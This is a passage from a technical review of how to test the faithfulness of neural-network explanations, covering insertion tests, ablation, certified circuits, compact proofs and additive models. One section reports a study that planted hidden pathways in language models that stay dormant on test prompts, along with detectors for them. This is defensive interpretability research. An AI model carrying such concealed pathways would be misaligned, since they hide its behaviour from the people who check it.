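Insertion tests have the same weakness, because they run the network on altered images. Zhang and McMillan call it *pathway rerouting* when an altered image regains the original prediction through different internal features. To see how much rerouting an insertion score could miss, they created Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), a method designed only to score high.

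EQO learns five masks, which keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. Each mask $\alpha$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel and blends the original image $x$ with a plain reference image $r$. To keep a share $k$ of an image with $m$ pixels, EQO minimizes

$$-f_c\bigl(\alpha\odot x+(1-\alpha)\odot r\bigr)+\beta\,\Bigl|\sum_p\alpha_p-km\Bigr|$$

where $f_c$ is the network's score for the predicted class and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes keeping too much or too little of the image. Each mask must include everything in the next smaller one, and the average of the five gives the final ranking of pixels.

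On 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network, EQO reached an average insertion score of 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet-50. The best of the established methods reached 0.487 and 0.566. But EQO's maps looked like scattered fragments. Its deletion scores were also the worst in the comparison on both networks, so someone who ran both output tests would have had some warning.

A similar problem had already appeared with feature visualizations, which are images optimized to strongly activate a chosen part of a network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary networks process these images very differently from natural ones. They also built networks whose visualizations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to the networks' normal behaviour.

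### Checking inside the network

Zhang and McMillan used three checks to find out whether EQO's high scores came from the original computation.

The black-image test starts from an entirely black picture and uses EQO to try to make the network predict each of the 999 classes it doesn't already predict. This succeeded for 92.8% to 100% of the classes on five convolutional networks and for 99.5% on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, even though the picture contained no object. EQO could draw patterns on the black picture because the reference in this test is zero after colour normalization, which is a greyish tone rather than black. The test applies EQO's optimized changes directly, while the insertion test uses only the ranking of pixels. The black-image test therefore shows that the optimizer can create evidence for a class, but it doesn't measure how much of the insertion score comes from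 such evidence.

A second check compares activations along the insertion sequence with those for the original image. In the last feature block of VGG16, the mean squared difference was 3.62 for EQO and between 0.57 and 1.17 for the established methods. Zhang and McMillan say that EQO also had lower cosine similarity than the established methods, but in their own results Integrated Gradients scored lower than EQO on both VGG16 (0.260 compared with 0.344) and ResNet-50.

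The third check is an ablation test. For each original image, it sets channels in the last feature block to zero one at a time, always choosing the channel whose removal lowers the predicted class's probability most. It stops when the probability has fallen to half its original value or less. Then it repeats the insertion test with those channels, $S$, held at zero throughout, and calculates

$$\rho=\frac{\text{insertion score with } S \text{ at zero}}{\text{insertion score of the intact network}}$$

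If the altered images depend on the same channels as the original, much of the score should disappear. EQO kept most of its score, with $\rho=0.793$ on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet-50. The 12 other methods in the main comparison, including four constrained versions of EQO, kept less, with $\rho$ between 0.357 and 0.458. Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels from VGG16 left $\rho$ at about 0.995 for nearly every method, so the number of channels removed doesn't explain the drop.

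### Keeping the optimizer near the original activations

Zhang and McMillan's remedy is a filter called ClipGrad. EQO updates a mask using gradients passed backwards through the network. ClipGrad sets the gradient to zero at any hidden unit that the proposed step would move farther from its value on the original image. If a unit was at 2 for the original and is now at 3, the optimizer can push it down but not further up. A looser version only stops the optimizer from activating units that were inactive on the original image.

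These are the results for VGG16. Dashes mark methods without a black-image result.

| Map | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | $\rho$ | Black-image success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | – |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.357 | – |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 94.7% |
| EQO, no moves away from original values | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.1% |
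| EQO, no activation of inactive units | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.1% |
| EQO, no decreases below original values | 0.557 | 0.080 | 0.424 | 95.2% |

Both main versions of ClipGrad brought $\rho$ back into the normal range and still had higher insertion scores than the established methods. The higher scores aren't evidence of greater faithfulness, because EQO optimizes insertion directly and most of the other methods don't. On a dataset of bird photographs, the strict version scored 0.724 on VGG16, slightly below GradCAM's 0.728.

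The last row shows that the checks can give conflicting results. A filter that only blocks decreases below the original values gives a normal $\rho$, but the optimizer can still produce almost any class from a black picture, so a normal $\rho$ doesn't rule out the problem. Integrated Gradients also has a low $\rho$, but its insertion score is so low that it had little room to fall.

ClipGrad doesn't provide a certificate. It filters the optimizer's steps rather than the activations, so the activations can still drift when a permitted change to the mask affects many units at once.

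### Does a high ρ mean a different route?

A high $\rho$ shows that the score survives without the selected channels, but it may survive through other channels that also supported the original prediction. For example, suppose three channels each have a value of 2, and the network subtracts 4 from their sum and converts the result, 2, to a probability of 0.88 with the sigmoid function. Setting one channel to zero lowers the probability to 0.5, and setting a second to zero lowers it to 0.12, so the procedure stops.

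Suppose an altered image raises the third channel from 2 to 6. The intact network gives a probability of almost 1, and the network with its first two channels set to zero gives 0.88. The ratio is therefore about 0.88, which is higher than EQO's average on either network, even though the third channel already supported the original prediction. The network uses the same route for both images, but the channels contribute in different proportions. Whether that counts as rerouting depends on how much the proportions matter to the user.

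No particular value of $\rho$ separates faithful maps from unfaithful ones. Zhang and McMillan say their measures rank methods rather than certify them. Typical values also vary between networks. For example, GradCAM's $\rho$ was 0.388 on VGG16 but 0.553 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. The contrast with EQO is more reliable than the absolute values. Zhang and McMillan repeated the test on VGG16 at three layers with three stopping points, and EQO had the highest $\rho$ by a wide margin in all nine combinations.

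That contrast disappeared on DeiT-Small. A vision transformer has no channels of the same kind, so the test masks patch tokens, which hold the transformer's information about each image patch. EQO's ratio was 0.453, slightly lower than those of two established methods, AttnLRP (0.467) and SLOC (0.462). The strict ClipGrad filter lowered it only to 0.397. A token mostly represents a place in the image, while a channel mostly represents a type of pattern, so masking tokens may be closer to deleting parts of the picture than to testing an internal route. The black-image test still separated the two versions of EQO, with success rates of 99.5% and 0.1%.

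The experiments also cover only some kinds of insertion test. EQO beat its constrained version whether the missing pixels were black or blurred, but Zhang and McMillan say that more realistic fills, such as ROAD's, may allow less rerouting.

### What ablation does to a network

Ablation gave a clear result for P and Q because it sent their final layers values that also occur without ablation. With the hidden unit set to zero, P's last layer receives 1 and 0, as it does for the input (1, 1). In a network with hundreds of channels, setting some of them to zero may produce a combination of values that no real image produces.

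Ablating part of a network can create a state that no real input produces, which can hide that part's importance. Suppose a network outputs $h+\mathrm{ReLU}(2-2h)$, where $h$ is a hidden unit whose value lies between 1 and 3 for every real image. The ReLU is then zero for every real image, so the output comes entirely from $h$. If $h=2$, the output is 2. Setting $h$ to zero raises the ReLU to 2, so the output doesn't change, and an ablation test would wrongly rate $h$ as unimportant.

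Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions easily produce unnatural activations. Suppose the activations for one class fill a circle of radius $r$. Taking the horizontal coordinate from the point $(r,0)$ and the vertical one from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is 41% farther from the centre than the edge of the circle. They prove a similar result for nearly all shapes and find unnatural activations in trained networks with three common methods. Some of these are harmless because the change doesn't affect the next layer's output. Others activate *hidden pathways* that the network doesn't use on real inputs, like the ReLU in the example.

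Distance from natural activations is a poor way to find the harmful cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal behaviour didn't change. Liu and Chen then altered activations to make a model change its answer, for example from "he" to "she" after "The king from Paris said that". They could tell exactly which successful changes had depended on the planted pathways by switching those pathways off.

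They tested detectors with a score that is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, because the successes that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations. Although the experiment used language models and altered activations directly instead of altering images, it is a reason not to treat the activation comparison in Zhang and McMillan's study as proof of a shared route.

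The experiment also supports their point about optimization. Distributed alignment search learns which direction in the activations to change. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were of kinds that show up in single units, 81% to 100% of the method's successes relied mainly on those pathways. On GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activations in later layers reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%, much as ClipGrad restrained EQO.

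Liu and Chen's own detector limits every later unit to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed single units outside their normal ranges. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A similar test could check attributions on image classifiers by limiting each unit to its range on real images of the class, then repeating the insertion test.

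Hidden pathways may be uncommon in models that nobody has tampered with. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the direction most likely to be genuine. Their check can miss pathways that keep every unit within its normal range.

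Even with natural activations, channels may be the wrong units to remove. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) points out that a network can spread two independent computations across all its neurons and still keep them separate. For example, one unit could store $u+v$ and another $u-v$, from which the next layer recovers $u$ and $v$. If $u=2$ and $v=0$, both units equal 2. Setting the first to zero makes the next layer recover $u=1$ and $v=-1$, so the ablation damages both computations. Removing channels that support a prediction could also disrupt other computations that the network uses on an altered image.

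The replacement value can also change the result. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists zeros, averages, values from other inputs and optimized values among the options, and says the result also depends on the output measure and the reference data. Zhang and McMillan chose zeros because replacing channels with their average values sometimes raised the insertion score, giving ratios above 1. They didn't test values from other images.

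### Attributions that follow a route

An attribution method can also include the internal route in its scores. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) splits a gradient map into the parts that pass through chosen hidden channels. For a channel with activation $h$, the sensitivity of output $y$ to pixel $x_i$ through that channel is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}$$

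and multiplying it by the pixel's value gives a contribution. The same calculation separates P from Q at (2, 1):

| Network | Contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ through the hidden unit | Direct contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 and −1 | 0 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Q | 0 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

The totals are the same, as implementation invariance requires, but the parts show that only P used its hidden unit. The parts describe small changes around one input, so they have the usual limits of gradients.

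Researchers agree less about how to extend Integrated Gradients to hidden units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes several versions that differ subtly and needn't satisfy the original axioms. One version treats the hidden activations as the input and moves them along a straight line, which can pass through combinations of activations that no input produces.

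*DifFRACT* (2026) tests internal attributions more directly, using the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. It builds a graph that predicts how strongly one internal feature influences another, then removes single features from the original model and compares the measured effects with the predictions. This can expose a graph that is internally consistent but does not match the model. The 86 target features came from the paper's own case studies, so the results may not hold for the model's other features.

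Internal evidence can't replace output tests either. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) argues that an active internal feature isn't necessarily sufficient evidence for a prediction, and that to find out what a model relies on, one has to change the image or search over parts of it. This is a fair objection to maps that only show where a layer was active, since later layers may not use that activity. But EQO searches over parts of the image, and its search still reached a good score without most of the original support.

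One way to avoid unnatural states is to restrict which changes count as a test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only with respect to changes that were part of the model's training, whether to its inputs or its internal variables. If a test masks words, for example, the model must have been trained on masked text. This makes the model's response to the test more meaningful, but the developer has to plan for it before training. An ordinary image classifier that was never trained with half of a picture's pixels missing, or with some of a layer's channels set to zero, doesn't meet the condition for tests that make those changes.

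## Can a guarantee cover the internal computation itself?

Ablation tests check only a finite number of images. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove statements about circuits, which are subsets of a network's components, that hold for every image in a region. To test a circuit, they leave its components running and replace the values of all the others, a method called patching. The circuit passes if its output stays within a chosen tolerance $\delta$ of the whole network's output.

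Such a certificate can distinguish networks P and Q, which no certified SHAP value can do. Suppose both inputs vary by up to 0.4 around (2, 1) and the hidden unit is set to zero. Q's output doesn't change anywhere in this region, because its hidden unit is already at zero. P's output falls by $x_1-x_2$, which can be as much as 1.8. With a tolerance of 0.5, the hidden unit can therefore be left out of Q's circuit but not P's.

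### Running the network beside its circuit

Verifiers normally take one network and one region of inputs. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the network and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network with a shared input, and ask the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. If $f_G$ is the whole network, $f_C$ the circuit, $\alpha$ the fixed patch values and $Z$ the region, the circuit is *input-robust* when

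$$|f_G(z)-f_C(z\mid\alpha)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z\in Z$$

The shared input makes the bounds tighter. In the example with Q, the network and the circuit both have outputs between 1.6 and 2.4. Bounding them separately allows a difference of up to 0.8 in either direction. In the joined network, bound propagation can cancel the $x_1$ terms and bound the difference at zero.

The result still depends on the patch values. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit *patching-robust* if, for a fixed image, it stays within tolerance no matter which image in the region supplies the values of the removed components. The joined network then has two inputs, the original image and the image that supplies the patch.

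P's hidden unit has the value 1 at (2, 1), and the choice of patch decides whether it seems to matter:

- Replacing it with zero changes the output by 1.
- Replacing it with its average over the region, which is also 1, changes nothing.
- Replacing it with any value it takes in the region, from 0.2 to 1.8, changes the output by up to 0.8.

With a tolerance of 0.5, a search that uses averages would drop a unit that the other two tests keep.

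But a small patching region makes this test very easy. If the region contains only the original image, the removed components keep their original values, and even an empty circuit passes. Hadad and colleagues got an empty circuit for one MNIST image when they required both kinds of robustness, and they excluded it from their results. In the patching test alone, verified MNIST circuits averaged 11 neurons when each pixel of the patch image could differ by up to 0.005, and 23 when it could differ by up to 0.05.

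### Results on four small networks

Hadad and colleagues search for circuits greedily. They start with the whole network, work backwards from the last layer, and remove each component if the circuit stays within tolerance without it. In the sampling version, they check this only on a batch of images, usually three from the same class. In the verified version, they use the verifier α,β-CROWN to check every image whose pixels differ from one of those images by at most $\varepsilon$.

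They then tested whether the circuits from each version stayed within tolerance over the whole region. GTSRB contains traffic signs, and TaxiNet contains synthetic runway images for steering a taxiing aircraft.

| Dataset | Components | $\varepsilon$ | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, verified | Sampled circuits that held | Time to find a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
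| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

All the verified circuits held, which was guaranteed because the search removes a component only after a successful proof. The sampling version took under a second per circuit. It tested only the images in its batch, though, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do if it also tested noisy copies.

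The same contrast appeared with patching. Depending on the dataset, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed the patching-robustness test. These figures exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, which were 31% of cases on CIFAR-10.

For the three image classifiers, the tolerance covers only the score of the correct class, which could move by up to 2 points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 5 on GTSRB. The other scores have no limit, so a certified circuit can predict a different class from the network. Hadad and colleagues also ran a version on MNIST that protects the correct class's lead over the runner-up. There, the guarantee held for 73% of sampled circuits, and verified circuits averaged 12 neurons, compared with 5 for sampled ones.

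Larger regions also leave fewer components to remove, as with sufficient feature sets. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, verified MNIST circuits contained 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average, and at $\varepsilon=0.01$, TaxiNet circuits contained 7.9 of the 8 filters. These circuits are nearly the whole network, so proving that they behave like it explains very little.

Some of the extra components may handle noise. For one bird photograph, the verified circuit kept a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit had dropped. On an altered copy of the photograph, this filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where most of the alteration was. Hadad and colleagues suggest that the filter helps stabilize the signal there. If so, that part of the circuit describes how the network withstands small alterations, which may have little to do with how it recognizes birds.

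### Sixteen exact circuits for one output

A circuit can match the network perfectly, with no tolerance at all, and still be only one of many that do. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six components and two yes-or-no inputs. It uses the operation XOR, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The components are

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0$$

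and the network combines all six with XOR. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do the two copies of $x_1\oplus x_2$, so the output is always $x_2$. A removed component counts as 0.

There are 64 possible circuits, and 16 of them reproduce the output for every input. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, which narrow the choice by different amounts:

| Grade | Requirement | Example | Circuits that qualify |
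|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the match | All six components | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the match | $v_1,v_2,v_3$ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the match | $v_2,v_4$ | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit matches | $v_1$ | 1 |

(Hadad and colleagues use $v_1$ to $v_5$ as their example of the weakest grade, but removing any one of those five breaks the match, so that circuit is also locally minimal.)

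The greedy search can remove $v_6$, but after that, removing any one component breaks a cancelling pair or loses $v_1$. It therefore stops with five components, whatever order it checks them in, although one would be enough.

The circuits also describe the computation differently. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ copies $x_2$, while $\{v_2,v_4\}$ combines the two inputs and then removes $x_1$ again. Both match exactly, and each needs all of its components to do so. A preference for the smaller circuit, $\{v_1\}$, isn't evidence about the network, which computed all six values and combined them.

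Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. By the standard of exact agreement, the mechanism in this example isn't identifiable, because 16 circuits meet that standard on all four possible inputs and there is no further data to rule any of them out.

Patching doesn't remove this ambiguity if the values of all the removed components come from the same input, because they still cancel and all 16 circuits pass. If each removed component can take its value from a different input, the values no longer cancel, and a circuit passes only if it includes $v_1$ to $v_5$. The smallest such circuit is unique, but four of its five components always cancel, and the test relies on states that the network can't reach, such as $v_2=0$ with $v_3=1$.

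The stronger minimality guarantees for larger networks also depend on this kind of mixing. A greedy search is certain to reach a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, a property called monotonicity. The XOR network isn't monotonic when removed components are set to 0, because adding $v_2$ to the valid circuit $\{v_1\}$ makes it invalid.

Hadad and colleagues prove monotonicity for circuits that are both input-robust and patching-robust, under two conditions. The patching region must include the input region, and any values that one group of components can take must be able to occur with any values that another group can take. The second condition is unlikely to hold exactly in a trained network, because neurons that respond to the same pixels have correlated activations.

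Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove that a circuit is the smallest. Hadad and colleagues look for *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. Every valid circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set of components that meets this requirement. For example, if $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ are blocking sets, every valid circuit has at least two components.

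For 50 MNIST images, researchers searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, checking among up to 6,579 candidates per image. Some greedy circuits matched the lower limit on circuit size, so if monotonicity holds, no smaller circuit exists for those images.

### Finding the same circuit again

Circuits also depend on the examples used to find them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), cited in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation. They examined EAP-IG, which scores the connections in a language model using integrated gradients, and found that paraphrasing the prompts could change the circuit markedly. This instability is a separate problem from identifiability. In the XOR example, the greedy search returns the same five components every time, even though 15 other circuits match the output equally well.

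To certify stability, Anani and colleagues adapt the voting method they had used for pixel labels. They delete each example from the set with probability $p$, run an existing discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. Each run counts as one vote to include or exclude each component, and the method tests the votes against a threshold $\tau$ as it did for pixels. The final circuit leaves out any component on which the method abstains.

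The certified radius $r$ is the number of examples that someone can add, delete or replace without reversing a certified decision. If all the edited examples happen to be deleted, the remaining examples are the same as before the edits, and this happens with probability $p^r$. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most $1-p^r$. A share above $\tau$ stays above one half if $p^r\ge1.5-\tau$, so

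$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

The image experiments used $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, which gives $r=1$. The guarantee therefore covers a change to one of the 50 images that represent a class. As with pixel labels, it protects only the majority decision.

For GPT-2 Small, a language model, Anani and colleagues report radii of up to 59 with 100 prompts and $p=0.99$. At that setting, about 37% of the random subsets contain no prompts. A component can therefore receive over 90% of the votes only if the algorithm also selects it when given no prompts, or if the procedure redraws the empty subsets, in which case the formula would need adjusting. This makes these large radii harder to interpret than the image results.

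Anani and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds for 100 ImageNet classes. They measured the overlap between each pair of runs by dividing the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one. The mean overlap was 0.973. Only the random deletions differed between runs, so this shows that 1,000 votes are enough for a repeatable result.

Neither the certificate nor the overlap shows that the circuit agrees with the network. Like the fixed map that ignores the image, an algorithm that always returned the same arbitrary channels would score perfectly on both.

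The circuits often give different answers from the full network. On ImageNet, certified circuits from ResNet-101 classified 95% of the images correctly, while the full network classified 78% correctly, so their answers must differ on at least 17% of the images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the figures were 94% and 7%, so the answers differ on at least 87%.

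Anani and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy as a sign that certification removes spurious features. But they tested each circuit only on images labelled with its own class, so a circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles. The circuits also scored 98% on ImageNet-O, which the paper describes as showing objects outside ImageNet's classes. This result looks more like a bias towards one class than better recognition. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would help settle the question.

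In practice, the method runs on much larger networks than verification does. It reuses the scores for each image, so all 1,000 votes took 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1.0 second for a single ordinary run.

### Turning an interpretation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use a human account of how a network works to prove a lower limit on the network's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

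Gross and colleagues found that the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4.

Running a transformer on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy without any interpretation. An interpretation makes the proof shorter, because one check can cover many inputs. For example, the list (5, 20, 60, 31) needs no check of its own if the transformer is right on simpler lists such as (5, 5, 60, 31) and (20, 20, 60, 31), with their first three numbers in every order. The attention head takes a weighted average, so the transformer can't do worse on the original list than on every simpler one. For anything the interpretation leaves unexplained, the proof assumes the worst possible value, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

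| Proof | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the full interpretation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ only in how the proof bounds a sum. Suppose $y$ lies between 0 and 10, $z$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the proof needs the minimum of $y+(-y+z)$. Bounding the two terms separately gives 0 − 10.1 = −10.1. Moving $-y$, the average of the second term, into the first term cancels the $y$ there and leaves only $z$ in the second. The bound is then 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, which is the true minimum.

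The proved accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of the interpretation's quality. It can be low because the proof uses a crude inequality, and it is highest for a proof that uses no interpretation. It is more informative when used to compare proofs of the same length and type.

Gross and colleagues made such a comparison. Some of their proofs assume that a number's attention weight depends only on the number's size. They measured how strongly size dominated attention in each transformer, and the proved accuracy was higher where it dominated more. In the clearest case, the strength of this pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the ratio of proved to true accuracy. This supports the idea that more faithful interpretations give tighter bounds, but all the transformers had learned the same simple task.

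Unlike a bound on an attribution score, a bound on accuracy covers the whole distribution of inputs and doesn't divide a single prediction among features. The theorem is also only about the model's outputs. A proof that P always outputs the larger of its inputs would work through two cases for its hidden unit, and a proof for Q would work through a different calculation, but the two theorems would be identical. Someone who wants to know the mechanism has to read the proof, not just the certified number.

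Later work has mostly proved other kinds of statements about the inside of a network. Hadad and colleagues provide certificates for circuits, and they cite 2025 work by Palumbo and colleagues that analyses the logic of learned circuits with abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis.

Compact proofs are hard to extend to larger networks mainly because small unexplained effects accumulate. If 1,000 independent errors of up to 0.01 are added, their sum is typically below 0.5, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a single layer. When they simplified each of several matrices before multiplying them, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting bound on accuracy was useless. They suggest that future work might estimate typical errors instead of worst-case ones,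 but such an estimate would not be a proof.

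## What changes for additive models, trees and text models?

SHAP values are hardest to interpret when features act together, because the formula has to divide a joint effect among them. An additive model has no joint effects. It computes

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

where $b$ is a constant and each $f_i$ depends on one feature only. In a neural additive model (NAM), each $f_i$ is a small neural network. Adding feature $i$ changes the output by the same amount whatever other features are present, so its SHAP value is

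$$\varphi_i=f_i(x_i)-\bar f_i$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the value of $f_i$ at the baseline or, under the marginal rule, its average over the background data. If a loan model adds 0.7 for an applicant's income and 0.2 for the average applicant, the exact SHAP value of income is 0.5. The 0.7 is a number that the model really computes, and the score reports it with a constant subtracted. It doesn't show how the small network arrived at 0.7, and the conditional rule can still spread the credit over correlated features.

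One product term is enough to lose this property. For example, $f=x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ outputs 3 at (1, 1), and with a baseline of zero each feature scores 1.5, with 1 from its own term and 0.5 from half of the product. The model never splits the product, so a description that matched its computation would list three terms, one of which belongs to the two features jointly.

### The smallest sufficient set

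Even in an additive model, SHAP values don't show which features determine the predicted class. Suppose a model computes $0.5+x_1+0.1x_2$, predicts class 1 if the result is at least zero, and has inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. At $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 0 because $x_1$ is at its average, and the SHAP value of $x_2$ is 0.1. But lowering $x_1$ to −1 changes the class, while changing only $x_2$ never does.

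In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove that a NAM's structure makes it practical to find the smallest set of features that is enough to fix the predicted class. For general networks, finding this set can take exponentially many verifier calls.

In the simplest case, each free feature varies within its own range, and there is a largest drop it can cause in the model's score. These drops add up, so a set of fixed features is sufficient if the free features' largest drops total no more than the score's distance from the decision threshold. Suppose that distance is 2 and four features can cause drops of 1.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. A procedure that starts by freeing the first feature can't free any other, so it reports the remaining three. That set is minimal, since removing any of the three would break the guarantee. Freeing the features with the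 smallest drops first allows three to be freed, for a total drop of 1.9, and leaves only one in the explanation.

Finding each drop exactly would take too much computation, so the algorithm uses a verifier to narrow an interval around each drop until no two features' intervals overlap. The verifier calls involve only the small one-feature networks and can run in parallel. Once the features are in order, a binary search finds the cut-off, and the number of calls to the full model grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

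The table compares the results with those of the greedy procedure from the earlier section on sufficient sets. It gives the average number of features in the explanation and the average time.

| Dataset | Smallest set | Greedy, listed order | Greedy, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 in 36 s | 16.6 in 635 s | 16.3 in 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 in 133 s | 12.4 in 474 s | 3.8 in 408 s |
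| HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 in 318 s | 15.6 in 146 s | 9.5 in 250 s |

The new algorithm wasn't always faster, and on HELOC it took longer than both greedy versions. On the Credit data, the greedy procedure with a good ordering found sets of nearly the same size as the new algorithm's.

People usually interpret a NAM by plotting each $f_i$ at many points. Bassan and colleagues tested this approach by replacing each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This produced smaller sets in five to seven seconds, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of them as sufficient on Credit and 25% on HELOC. Some of the others may also be sufficient, if the verifier ran out of time on them. Still, even for one-feature functions, which are about as easy to inspect as neural networks get, conclusions drawn from samples often couldn't be confirmed.

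### Adding interactions back

NAMs get this convenience by leaving out interactions, which many prediction tasks need. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study models that also include terms for small groups of features, such as $f_{12}(x_1,x_2)$. They prove that even with a fixed limit on the number of features per term, finding the smallest sufficient set can be as hard as for a general network. In that case, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can find it with a polynomial number of verifier calls. The theorem holds for some limit that it doesn't specify, so it doesn't by itself settle the case of pairs.

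Finding the worst case is harder when a free feature appears in several terms, because the value that is worst for one term may be good for another. For example, suppose $x_2$ is free and appears in two terms, which are −2 and 3 if $x_2=0$, and 3 and −2 if $x_2=1$. Their sum is 1 either way, so the class is safe. Taking the worst value of each term separately gives −4, which can't occur.

Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around this. The first keeps the pessimistic assumption and uses *strongly sufficient* sets, which keep the class the same even when a shared feature can take a different value in each term. Any such set is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may be larger than necessary. The second merges terms that share features, directly or through other terms, into separate groups. If every group is small, the groups behave like the single features of a NAM, and the algorithm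 finds the smallest ordinary sufficient set.

They tested both on nine tabular datasets, using models that include terms for pairs of features. The strongly sufficient sets were smaller on average than those of both greedy baselines on only four datasets, although the method was faster on eight. The merged version, which was tested on models with fewer interactions, gave the smallest sets on all nine. On HELOC, its sets contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the baselines. It was slower than at least one baseline on California Housing and Diabetes, though the paper's text mentions only California Housing.

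Several of the greedy baselines' average times are just below 3,600 seconds, which suggests a one-hour time limit. A greedy search that stops early keeps features it hasn't checked, so part of the difference in size may come from the limit.

The merged version also gets harder to solve as models become more expressive. On the Bike Sharing data, accuracy rose from 91.6% with pairs to 93.0% with groups of up to four features, but with groups that large the algorithm no longer solved every case.

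### Two exact answers for one tree

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and outputs the value at the leaf it reaches. Exact SHAP values take only polynomial time for trees, because each leaf depends only on the features tested on the way to it. Take a leaf with value $w$ and a single baseline. Let $a$ be the number of features that pass the leaf's tests with their actual value but not with their baseline value, and $b$ the number for which the reverse is true. (If a feature fails with both values, no set reaches the leaf.) The tree reaches the leaf exactly when all $a$ features are present and all $b$ are absent. By the same argument about random orderings that gives the branch weights in Verified SHAP, the leaf contributes

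$$w\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\quad\text{and}\quad -w\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

to each feature in the first and second group. Adding these up over the leaves gives every exact score. For the marginal rule, the calculation averages over the background examples, and for a forest it adds up the trees.

TreeSHAP, the usual software for this task, also offers a *path-dependent* value function that needs no background data. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the function follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it.

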